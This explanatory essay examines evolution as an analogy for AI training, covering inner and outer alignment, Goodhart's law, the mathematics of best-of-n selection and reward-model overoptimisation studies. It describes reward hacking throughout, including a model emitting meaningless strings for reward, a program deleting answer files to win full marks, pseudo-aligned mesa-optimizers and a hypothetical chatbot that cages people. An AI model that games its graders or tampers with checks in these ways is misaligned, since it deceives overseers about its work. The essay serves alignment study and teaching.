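# Evolution as an analogy for training AI: what is selected and what was intended

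## What is being compared with what?

The evolution analogy compares natural selection with the training of AI models. Natural selection kept whichever brains helped their owners leave descendants, and AI developers keep whichever models score best on the tasks they set. Both processes produce minds that nobody wrote line by line, and many people who work on AI safety use evolution to predict what training will produce. They draw two lessons from it. The first is that selecting on a score produces a high score, but may not produce the quality the score was meant to measure. The second is that the resulting mind will not care about the score. People easily confuse the two lessons because the same examples, sweet food and contraception, are used to discuss both, but the lessons rest on different evidence.

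### Natural selection

Natural selection takes place in any population whose members vary, whose offspring resemble their parents, and in which some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they vary. Biologists usually credit this formulation to Richard Lewontin. *The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, points out that these conditions require the difference in reproduction to be non-random but do not specify its cause. The cause can be a cold winter or a farmer's preference for certain pigeons.

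Small advantages compound over generations. In the simplest model, which ignores chance and sex, a variant with share p of the population has odds of p/(1 − p). If its bearers leave a fraction s more offspring than their rivals, those odds grow by a factor of 1 + s every generation. With a one per cent advantage, a variant that begins in one animal out of a thousand reaches half the population after about 690 generations. The variant spreads because it helped past animals reproduce in the places where they happened to live, and nothing in the calculation refers to the future or to a purpose.

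An animal's relatives also carry copies of its genes. A gene that leads an animal to have one fewer offspring can therefore spread if it helps a full sibling have more than two extra. Biologists account for this with inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations, including its effect on relatives, weighted by how closely related they are.

### Training a model

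Modern AI systems are neural networks. A network is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) starts with the task of telling cats from dogs. The network has to turn the 30,000 numbers in a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels into one answer, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. Developers choose the form of the formula and a cost function, which measures how wrong the answers are on a set of labelled pictures. They adjust the parameters to reduce the cost, then test the network on pictures that weren't used in training, because a network can do perfectly on familiar pictures just by memorising them.

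The tuning method is gradient descent. For every parameter at once, the computer works out how the error would change if that number were slightly larger, and it moves the number a little in whichever direction lowers the error:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the measured error, ∇L for the list of slopes (one per parameter) and η for a small step size. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, is trained to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of words. The trained model works, but nobody can look at 500 billion parameters and see what behaviour they encode, as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

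A network that predicts text well will continue a document. Developers who want an assistant or an agent usually add reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the parameters shift so that the behaviour becomes more likely if the score, called the reward, was high. In its barest version the update is

θ ← θ + η R ∇log π(a)

where a is the action the model took, π(a) is the probability the network had given to that action, and R is the reward. So R sets the size of a step. It need not appear anywhere inside the network, much as an animal's tally of grandchildren need not appear anywhere in its brain. And the step strengthens whatever led to the action, including features of the network that had nothing to do with why the developer liked the result.

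### The parts side by side

Writers who use the analogy line the parts up roughly like this.

| In evolution | In AI training | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Code and training recipe | Yes: some pair the genome with the network's parameters |
| Brain | Trained network | Little, as a pairing of roles |
| Lifetime | Episode (one attempt at a task) | Yes: some pair a lifetime with a whole training run |
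| Inclusive genetic fitness | Reward | Yes: developers choose a reward, and nobody chose fitness |
| Ancestral environment | Test environment, where candidates earn their scores | Little, though developers can redesign theirs |

The genome is the hardest part of the analogy to place. Natural selection alters DNA, which works as a recipe for growing a brain and in humans contains about three billion bases, or 750 megabytes. Gradient descent alters the network's connections directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, are the analogy's best-known defenders. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call this difference in how much information can get through the most important one they know of. They say the two processes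 are alike in that both adjust internal parts by reference to outward behaviour alone.

What a writer matches to the genome also determines what counts as a lifetime, and the usual pairings are not quite consistent with each other. If the genome corresponds to the parameters, then training corresponds to evolution and a lifetime is one episode. If it corresponds to the code and recipe, then a training run corresponds to one animal's lifetime of learning, and evolution corresponds to the slow process of laboratories trying out recipes and keeping the ones that work. That makes evolution a case of two-level optimisation, in which a slow outer process selects learners and each learner then learns by a faster inner process. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives an everyday example. Evolution supplied the hunger, and the writer worked out that he could satisfy it by opening the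 fridge and eating a slice of Swiss cheese.

The row for fitness is disputable for a different reason. Unlike fitness, a reward is a number computed by a program that a developer wrote and can rewrite. Arguably, "fitness" only names whatever got an animal's genes into later generations. If so, saying that nature selected for fitness adds little to saying that it selected for mating, foraging and avoiding disease.

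### Three gaps

Suppose a designer wants to breed helpful assistants on a computer. Each candidate is a simulated brain that steers a figure around a simulated village for a day. Helpfulness is hard to measure, so villagers give a figure a gold token whenever it helps them, and the designer scores each brain by how many tokens its figure holds at the end of the day. The designer keeps the top-scoring tenth of the brains, copies them with random changes, and repeats the simulation thousands of times. Computer scientists call this evolutionary search.

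The designer can choose the wrong score. Here the intended goal was help, but the selection criterion, which determines what brains persist, was tokens. A brain that picks pockets outscores an honest helper, and so does one that breaks fences and collects a token for mending each one. This is a failure of outer alignment, the match between the selection criterion and the intended goal.

Even if the designer repairs the score so that tokens track help exactly, the brains may still not want tokens. One might have a drive to approach anything gold, and another might want the villagers' thanks. Either drive leads a brain to collect tokens, because in the village the gold things are tokens and thanks come with them. Gold and thanks are proxies, things that accompanied the criterion during selection and that the brain pursues instead of it. This is a failure of inner alignment, the match between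 what the selected system pursues and what the selection rewarded.

Then the designer puts the winning brain in charge of a robot in a hospital, where nobody carries tokens and the gold objects are the patients' wedding rings. This difference between the test environment and the place where the brain is later used is called a distribution shift. The brain's motive hasn't changed, but motives that always produced the same behavior in the village can now produce different behavior.

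Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment, and they have a tidy case of how a shift exposes an inner gap. An agent learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The reward is

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

but on the training mazes this takes the same value as

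O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise.

In mazes where the doors are the only red things, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things score the same, however many such mazes are used. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first agent goes to the doors and the second goes to the red objects. Hubinger and colleagues call the door-seeker robustly aligned and the red-seeker pseudo-aligned. The red-seeker is worrying because it is still just as good at navigating mazes, but it uses that skill to reach something other than the doors it was meant to find.

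An inner gap doesn't always make things worse for the designer. If the score is bad enough, a brain that ignores it may be better than one that pursues it. In the village where thieves prosper, a figure that happens to care about the villagers is misaligned with the criterion but closer than its rivals to what the designer intended, though its rivals will tend to outscore it.

Natural selection has no designer and no intended goal, so human evolution cannot show that a designer's score will miss the designer's intention. It can illustrate how people's motives differ from the criterion they were selected on, inclusive genetic fitness, and what happens to that difference in a new setting. Soares gives an example of both in an interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where he says that a small difference between what our ancestors pursued and what selection favoured became a big one once people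 had the technology to make Oreos and Doritos. Evidence about the gap between intention and score has to come from cases in which somebody chose the criterion, such as animal breeding, evolutionary search on computers and AI training itself.

The lack of a designer also makes human evolution a weaker guide to how AI training will turn out. Kraus observes that no engineer could pause human evolution, see how it was going, add clever test cases and change course.

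### Two arguments

The outer argument runs:

1. A designer wants some quality but selects candidates on a score.
2. Selection keeps the candidates with the highest scores, whatever route they took to them.
3. Some candidates within reach of the search score highly without having the quality.
4. So strong selection on the score yields high scorers, and yields the quality only so far as it was the best available route to the score.

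The inner argument runs:

1. Natural selection shaped human beings by the criterion of inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Human beings do not, as a rule, want inclusive genetic fitness. They want other things, which went along with it in the ancestral environment.
3. AI training resembles natural selection in the respects that brought this about.
4. So AI systems will want things other than what their training rewarded.
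5. Once they have options that training never offered, they will pursue those things at the expense of what it rewarded.

The outer argument doesn't depend on any claim about minds, so it would also hold for a strain of wheat. Its weak point is premise 3, because the scoring method may be good enough, or the search limited enough, that every high-scoring candidate the search can find is what the designer wanted.

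The inner argument generalises from one case, and it too depends mostly on premise 3. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, Doomimir defends the generalisation by saying that human evolution is the only example anyone has of an outer process of optimisation producing a general intelligence. Simplicia grants that nobody should expect a mind to mirror the criterion that shaped it, but denies that this makes training impossible to aim. She cites a network trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Researchers who examined its workings found that it had learned a genuine procedure for modular addition. Doomimir answers that such results depend on the particular training data, later inputs and method of search, and so don't justify trusting training in general. That seems correct, but it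 applies equally to his own example, since the human outcome also depended on one ancestral environment, one later world and one method of search.

The two arguments can both be true of AI training in general, but they lead to different predictions about any single system. For example, what researchers call a reward-seeking model works out what its grader will score highly and produces that, whether or not it is what the developers intended. Such a model supports the outer argument but fits the inner one poorly, because it does aim for a high score.

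### How the idea developed

The idea behind the inner argument predates worries about AI training. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins noted that genes act slowly, by directing the making of proteins, while an animal may have a fraction of a second to dodge a predator. He compared genes to a chess programmer, who cannot intervene during a game and has to build in whatever the program will need beforehand. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides applied this reasoning to psychology. In a passage quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, they wrote that natural selection cannot tailor an individual's behaviour to a specific situation, so organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

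Yudkowsky took the title of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) from that line. The essay uses taste buds, toasters and screwdrivers to show that the designer and the designed thing are separate. A toaster does not reshape itself when someone tries to cram in a whole loaf, because the purpose of making toast existed only in the designer's mind. Taste buds had no designer, only a long line of ancestors who liked sugar, ate and reproduced.

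In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses evolution as a possible way to build a safe machine. It is one candidate solution to what he calls the value-loading problem, which is how to get an artificial agent to pursue a chosen value as a final goal. The reading-group digest *Superintelligence 20* lists the candidates at that point in the book, which include writing the values out by hand, evolutionary selection, reinforcement learning, letting the machine pick up values from experience as people do, and starting it on provisional values to replace later. Evolution looks promising at first because it has produced creatures with human values at least once.

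Bostrom's objection is the outer argument. He describes evolution as a search that alternates between generating candidates and discarding those that score badly. A powerful search may find something that satisfies the formal criterion but violates expectations nobody thought to write down. A criterion that captured everything the designers cared about would remove the danger, but anyone able to write it would already have solved the value-loading problem. He also objects on moral grounds that natural selection involved starvation, parasites and predation, and that faithfully rerunning it with minds like ours might repeat that suffering inside a computer.

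In 2014, Bostrom's view of reinforcement learning was nearly the reverse of the inner argument. He assumed the learner's final goal would be future reward, and feared that a clever enough learner would seize control of the reward signal. A leading worry at the time was that trained agents would want reward too much.

Hubinger and colleagues allowed for the other possibility. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through options for those that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. They say most organisms are likewise bundles of rules of thumb that selection put in place, whereas human brains do search. Gradient descent might similarly produce a network that searches, which they call a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they gloss as "below". Its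 objective would be whatever happened to produce good scores in training, and that objective would drive its behaviour once training ended. In a footnote, they call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but warn that the analogy will not stand up to intense scrutiny.

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), relies much more heavily on the analogy. He calls humans' failure to pursue fitness his "central analogy" for what will happen when an AI system can master fields far outside its training. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which the system's abilities carry over to the new fields but its good behaviour does not. (The later review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* finds the same idea in Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, also from 2022.) Soares argues that this happens because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, so capable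 minds converge, while nothing comparable pulls their goals towards the ones their makers prefer.

Soares uses the analogy to answer a natural objection, which Ernest Davis had raised in response to Bostrom. Davis wrote that an AI able to manipulate people would have to understand human morality, and that it was then hard to see the technical difficulty in getting it to comply. Soares points out that people today understand inclusive genetic fitness perfectly well but show no wish to rewire themselves to eat only for its sake, so understanding a criterion does not guarantee caring about it. He also concedes, in a parenthesis, that human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee such trouble and adjust their training. That concession matters more than its placement suggests, since it bears directly on premise 3 of the inner argument.

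The fullest popular statement is the chapter "You Don't Get What You Train For" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares describe three gaps between four stages: what executives imagine they are commanding, what the AI is actually trained to do, which motives it develops, and how it satisfies those motives once it has more power. Their example is an invented chatbot, Mink, whose makers train it to delight its users. In the version with "zero complications", Mink wants precisely what its training rewarded, so once it has power it keeps people drugged or caged and delights them with little effort. This is an outer failure with no inner one. In the next version, Mink prefers synthetic conversation partners to people, a substitution that Yudkowsky and Soares compare to birth control. In a stranger version, it has come to like strings of nonsense that resemble delight only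 in its internal code, as sucralose resembles sugar only to the tongue.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer these as predictions. They claim that the path from training to motive will be complicated, and the history of life supports them on that. They then conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, which does not follow from unpredictability alone. It also requires the premise that most of the things a mind could want are incompatible with people thriving. That may be true across all possible wants, but training does not draw from them evenly, and Simplicia and Doomimir never agree on how strongly it favours the ones near what developers reward.

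## What does selecting the top scorer do to the quality the designer wanted?

We can test much of the outer argument with arithmetic before looking at any animal or AI system. A designer who selects the top scorer on an imperfect score can lose a little of the quality they wanted or all of it, depending on how the errors in the score are distributed.

### The Price equation

George Price, who was trying to rederive the theory of kin selection, found an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Let z be the amount of the trait an individual has, and let w be its relative fitness, meaning its number of offspring divided by the population's average. The change in the average of z is

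Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The second term covers changes between parent and offspring, such as those caused by mutation. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring, and E is an average over all parents, weighted by w so that parents with more offspring count more.

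Suppose the designer of the simulated village still keeps the top tenth of the brains but now makes ten copies of each, so w is 10 for the kept brains and 0 for the others. Suppose also that one brain in a hundred picks pockets, and every pickpocket outscores every honest brain. Let z be 1 for a pickpocket and 0 for anyone else. Then Cov(w, z) is 0.01 × 10 − 0.01 = 0.09, so pickpockets go from 1 per cent of the population to 10 per cent. After one more round they are the whole population. If random changes remove the ability to pick pockets from one in twenty of the pickpockets' copies, the second term is −0.005, and pickpockets are 9.5 per cent of the population after the first round.

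The derivation requires no biology. The new average is E(w(z + Δz)), the old one is E(w)E(z) because w averages 1, and subtracting the old from the new leaves the two terms. Frank (2025) points out in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that the equation only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. So it can't be wrong, but it can't forecast much, because predicting the next generation requires measuring the covariance again. Animal breeders use a special case called the breeder's equation, and the Trait Selection Decomposition applies a similar decomposition to models in reinforcement learning.

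The equation is useful here because it identifies the quantity that matters. If the number of copies rises in a straight line with the score S, a trait spreads in proportion to Cov(S, z), whatever the designer hoped for. The designer's hopes concern one particular trait, quality. Write the score as quality plus error, S = Q + X. Then

Cov(S, Q) = Var(Q) + Cov(X, Q)

Selecting on the score therefore raises average quality unless the covariance between error and quality is negative enough to cancel the first term, Var(Q). That can happen in the village, because a figure that spends the day stealing tokens has no time left for helping. It happens most easily when the candidates differ little in quality, because Var(Q) is then small.

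### The best of a hundred

Suppose that quality and error are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The designer draws 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. AI developers call this best-of-n selection. They also use it to choose among a model's answers, by having the model write n answers and returning the one that a scoring program ranks first.

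The score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, which makes the winner's expected score 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. To find how much of that is quality, use the rule for normal variables:

E(Q | S = s) = s × Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(X))

Quality and luck have equal variance, so on average half of the winner's score is quality and half is luck. The winner's expected quality is about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the designer could select on quality itself.

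*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this shortfall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item was worth. In this example, the score overstates the winner's quality, but harder selection still improves that quality. With 1,000 candidates, the expected score rises to 4.58 and expected quality rises to 2.29, so an imperfect score is not enough to make strong selection harmful. The shortfall is also often called Goodhart's law, which is best known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." That wording exaggerates the problem in this example.

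### A rare loophole

Now suppose the score has a loophole. One candidate in 100 has a trick that outweighs everything else in the score, so if any candidate in the pool has it, the winner has it. Candidates with the trick do nothing useful, so their quality is 0, the same as the average candidate's.

The chance that a pool of n candidates contains at least one with the trick is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If no candidate has it, the contest goes as before.

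| Candidates | Winner's expected quality without the loophole | Chance that someone has the trick | Winner's expected quality with the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 10% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | over 99.99% | 0.00 |

Expected quality peaks at about 1.08, with 22 or 23 candidates, and then falls. The scoring method and the source of candidates stay the same, but a larger search is more likely to include the rare candidate whose score does not reflect its quality. Small trials are therefore poor evidence about large searches. A designer who tried the procedure once on ten candidates would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong.

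With 1,000 candidates, selecting the top scorer is no better for the designer than picking at random. The result is worse if the trick lowers quality. If candidates that use it have a quality of −5, the top scorer among 100 has an expected quality of about −2.5.

### The tail of the error

The loophole is a crude example of an error with a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors are rare, but far less rare than in a normal distribution. If quality and error are both normal, a candidate who scores 10 most likely has 5 of each, because two values of 5 are far more probable together than a single value of 10. If the chance of an error above x instead falls as 1/x³, an error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 candidates, while a quality above 5 occurs once in about 3.5 million. Almost all candidates who score 10 then have ordinary quality and a large error.

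In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two results about scoring errors that are independent of quality. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold approaches the population average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, their expected quality grows without bound.

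El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, looked instead at the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation goes to zero as selection gets harder, and strong if it turns negative. When quality is bounded and the error follows a power law (like 1/x³ above), they find the strong version. When both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail, so a score can be an excellent guide despite extreme errors if quality varies even more. The normal example counts as weak even though average quality there never stops rising, so a correlation that goes to zero at the top doesn't by itself mean that harder selection has stopped improving quality.

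If errors are independent of quality, the candidates who clear any threshold are at least as good on average as the population, because a candidate's chance of clearing it never falls as its quality rises. Selection can do worse than picking at random only if the errors depend on quality, as with the damaging trick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of quality, yet expected quality goes to minus infinity because extreme errors are most common among the worst candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a case in which high errors go with low quality and a lighter-tailed error makes quality fall faster, which reverses the usual advice about tails.

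El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose users come to prefer whatever they have already seen, an effect the designer's measure underestimates. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure has a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction, which most people would consider good. But the algorithm that scores highest on the measure, with 61,099, scores only 986 on real satisfaction, while the best available algorithm would have scored 56,539. This is a toy model, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't present it as evidence about real platforms, but it shows that a high overall correlation guarantees little about the top scorer.

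### Selecting against a learned reward

Chatbot developers often select on a score produced by a neural network called a reward model. It learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and predicts which answer a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how real quality changes as developers optimize harder for such a score.

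Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a GPT-3-era language model against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

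As their measure of how hard they had pushed they used the KL divergence, which compares the optimised model's distribution of answers with the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α is roughly the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly the gain fades. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), then falls, reaching zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with n up to 1,000. They then tested it with n up to 60,000, and it predicted the result. However, that sixtyfold increase in n raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

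Larger proxies and more data both gave higher peaks, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Penalising KL divergence, the usual safeguard, worked like stopping early and did not improve the trade-off, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

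Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes answers outside the range where the proxy learned its rules. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The term comes from a four-part classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent normal noise, the half-and-half rule from the best-of-100 example would apply, and the gold reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues call that effect regressional Goodhart, another of the four types. In causal Goodhart, the proxy rewards something that accompanies quality but doesn't cause it, so producing more of it doesn't improve the answer. In adversarial Goodhart, the model deliberately manipulates the proxy, but Gao and colleagues thought their models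 were too weak to do that.

Kwa and colleagues report results that fit this account. They used open reward models to score 30,000 random strings and 16,000 model-written ones, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. If that is typical, the usual reason for a falling curve is probably that errors depend on the kind of answer being judged, rather than that a few errors are enormous.

A major limitation of the experiment is that it uses the gold model in place of people, so these curves don't show any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want.

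Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as best-of-n draws more answers, and that a more pessimistic score removes the fall. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves that well-tuned best-of-n is the best possible method for winning pairwise comparisons, and that it is still open to reward hacking. The paper also gives a variant that provably avoids reward hacking.

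Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point, but this can't hold for every kind of score. For example, if all possible answers are ranked by score from 0 to 1 and an answer at rank x has quality x − x¹⁰ + x¹⁰⁰⁰, then the highest-scoring of n answers has expected quality n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + n/(n + 1000). This rises to 0.52 at n = 3, drops to about 0.17 near n = 100 and then climbs towards 1. A single peak is common in experiments, but a developer who stops at one can't be sure that quality wouldn't climb higher at a larger n.

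How hard a developer can safely push depends on how much the reward model has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. It is nearly the best-of-100 example again, since Aouad and colleagues derive it from picking among normally distributed candidates on the basis of limited comparisons. The logarithm makes data an expensive remedy. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the gain means raising M to its fourth power, for instance from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

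In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, slightly wrong objective tends to produce catastrophe. Under those conditions, random behaviour is safe, and a suitable limit on the agent's capability gives good results.

### How close selection is to gradient descent

Breeding brains and adjusting parameters are formally close, although they look different. This weakens the obvious objection that developers mostly adjust parameters.

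In an evolution strategy, the computer makes N copies of a network, adds random noise εᵢ to the parameters of each, scores the copies and moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

θ ← θ + α (1/N) Σ Rᵢ εᵢ

Here α sets the step size and Rᵢ is the score of copy i, relative to the others. For small noise of size σ, the score of a copy is about R(θ) + σ εᵢ·∇R(θ). Multiplying this by εᵢ and averaging over many copies removes the first term, because the noise is as often positive as negative, and turns the second into σ∇R(θ). This gives an estimate of the gradient without computing any derivatives. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* to tune language models with billions of parameters, with only 30 copies per step.

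Even a population is unnecessary. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, consider one network with parameters x and error U. They propose a small random mutation to every parameter at once. If the error does not go up they accept it, and if the error rises by ΔU they accept it with probability e^(−βΔU). As the mutation size σ shrinks, the network moves according to

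dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise

which is gradient descent with noise added. The mutations have no preferred direction, but the rejections fall on those that lead uphill, so the average movement is downhill. Whitelam and colleagues observed the match in simulations with mutations of ordinary size too. It does not cover more elaborate schemes that alter a network's wiring or let members of a population exchange parts.

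Reinforcement learning has its own counterpart in biology, the replicator equation. If a share pᵢ of a population plays strategy i, with fitness fᵢ against a population average of f̄, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Now let pᵢ be the probability that a single model uses strategy i, and let each probability depend on an adjustable number ηᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ. The basic reinforcement-learning update, called policy gradient, becomes

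dηᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the strategy's expected reward and r̄ the model's average. A variant called the natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change. It removes the factor pᵢ on the right, and the result is exactly the replicator equation. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) builds a training method on this match, and Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, extends it to traits that vary continuously.

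That leftover factor pᵢ affects how quickly a model learns to exploit a loophole. Suppose the loophole is a rare strategy that earns more than the usual one. Under the replicator equation, a strategy that starts at one in a million takes about twice as long to reach half the population as one that starts at one in a thousand. Under the plain policy gradient, it takes about a thousand times as long, because the model rarely tries the strategy and so is rarely rewarded for it. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore depends much more than natural selection on how common a strategy was at the start.

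### Which variants, and which of the equals

These equivalences describe how a system changes from its current state, but not which variants it can reach or which of several equally good ones it will find.

Frank's version of the Price equation describes precisely which changes selection or training can produce. In natural selection, the covariance matrix of the population's traits multiplies the push towards higher fitness. A population therefore cannot respond in a direction in which it has no variation, however much fitness it would gain. Simple gradient descent replaces that matrix with a constant, so the model can change in any direction in which the error has a slope. Best-of-n selection is the most limited, since it can only pick answers that the existing model already writes. Reinforcement learning changes the model after every step, so a trick that was very rare at the start can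 become common enough to find later.

Models that score about equally on the tasks they were trained for can still differ on others. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, once with an evolution strategy and once with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that rates each answer against others to the same prompt. Accuracy was similar, but the evolution strategy moved the parameters about 90 to 100 times as far, in a nearly unrelated direction. Hoy and colleagues explain most of that distance as a random walk through directions that don't affect performance on the task. Those directions can still affect performance on other tasks. After all four tasks, accuracy on a general-knowledge test had dropped from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent under the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3 per cent under GRPO,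 while a test of following instructions showed the opposite pattern.

Researchers disagree about how general the forgetting is. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) argues that evolution strategies cause it, but *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that the earlier evidence came from one model, one training task and a small training set, and may show only overfitting.

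Training methods that reach similar reward can also differ in whether the model cheats. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for answers close in length to the shortest correct one. With little or no KL penalty, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols, which earn full reward if they are the right length. The evolution strategy reached about the same reward and never did this. They suggest that an evolution strategy improves the average score of many networks with similar parameters, so it gains little from a trick that works only at one exact setting. That is plausible, but the comparison covers one model on one task, and a stronger KL penalty also stopped GRPO from cheating.

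*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a model is a mixture of fixed strategies and two of them tie for the highest reward, policy gradient increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Under the replicator equation, their ratio would stay the same.

To make the consequences easy to see, they also trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when the prompt carries the label A and refuses when it carries the label B, and "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on prompts labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. After this, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent under label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero under label B, although the questions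 were the same. A character who answered correctly under both labels would have earned as much reward as Alice, but neither of the original characters did this, and training on 480 prompts did not produce one that did.

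## What happened when people ran evolution on computers?

People who run evolution on a computer choose the selection criterion themselves, so they can compare what they wanted, what they scored and what evolved. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 first-hand accounts of results that surprised the experimenters, drawn from the work of more than 50 researchers. Many describe failures of outer alignment in which the whole mechanism is visible.

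### Falling over, deleting the answers and crashing the opponent

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks, each with a small neural network driving its joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and fell over. This scores well because a 20-metre tower that topples flat moves its middle 10 metres sideways, which averages one metre per second, about the pace of a slow walk. Some creatures also somersaulted, which kept them moving for longer. Falling only requires height, while walking requires several limbs to push in the right order, so random changes produce a good faller much more easily. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

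Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping and had to correct his scoring rule more than once. He first scored creatures by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then scored the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Scores rose nearly tenfold, but the creatures still did not jump. Each was a long pole with a heavy head, and it scored by tipping over so that its foot swung into the air.

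GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving its code, and it scores each variant by how many of the user's tests it passes. Researchers gave it a broken sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. The winning repair always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. One variant deleted the files. The scoring code then gave full marks to every program in the population, including obviously broken ones, so the covariance between score and quality was zero and further selection could not improve the programs.

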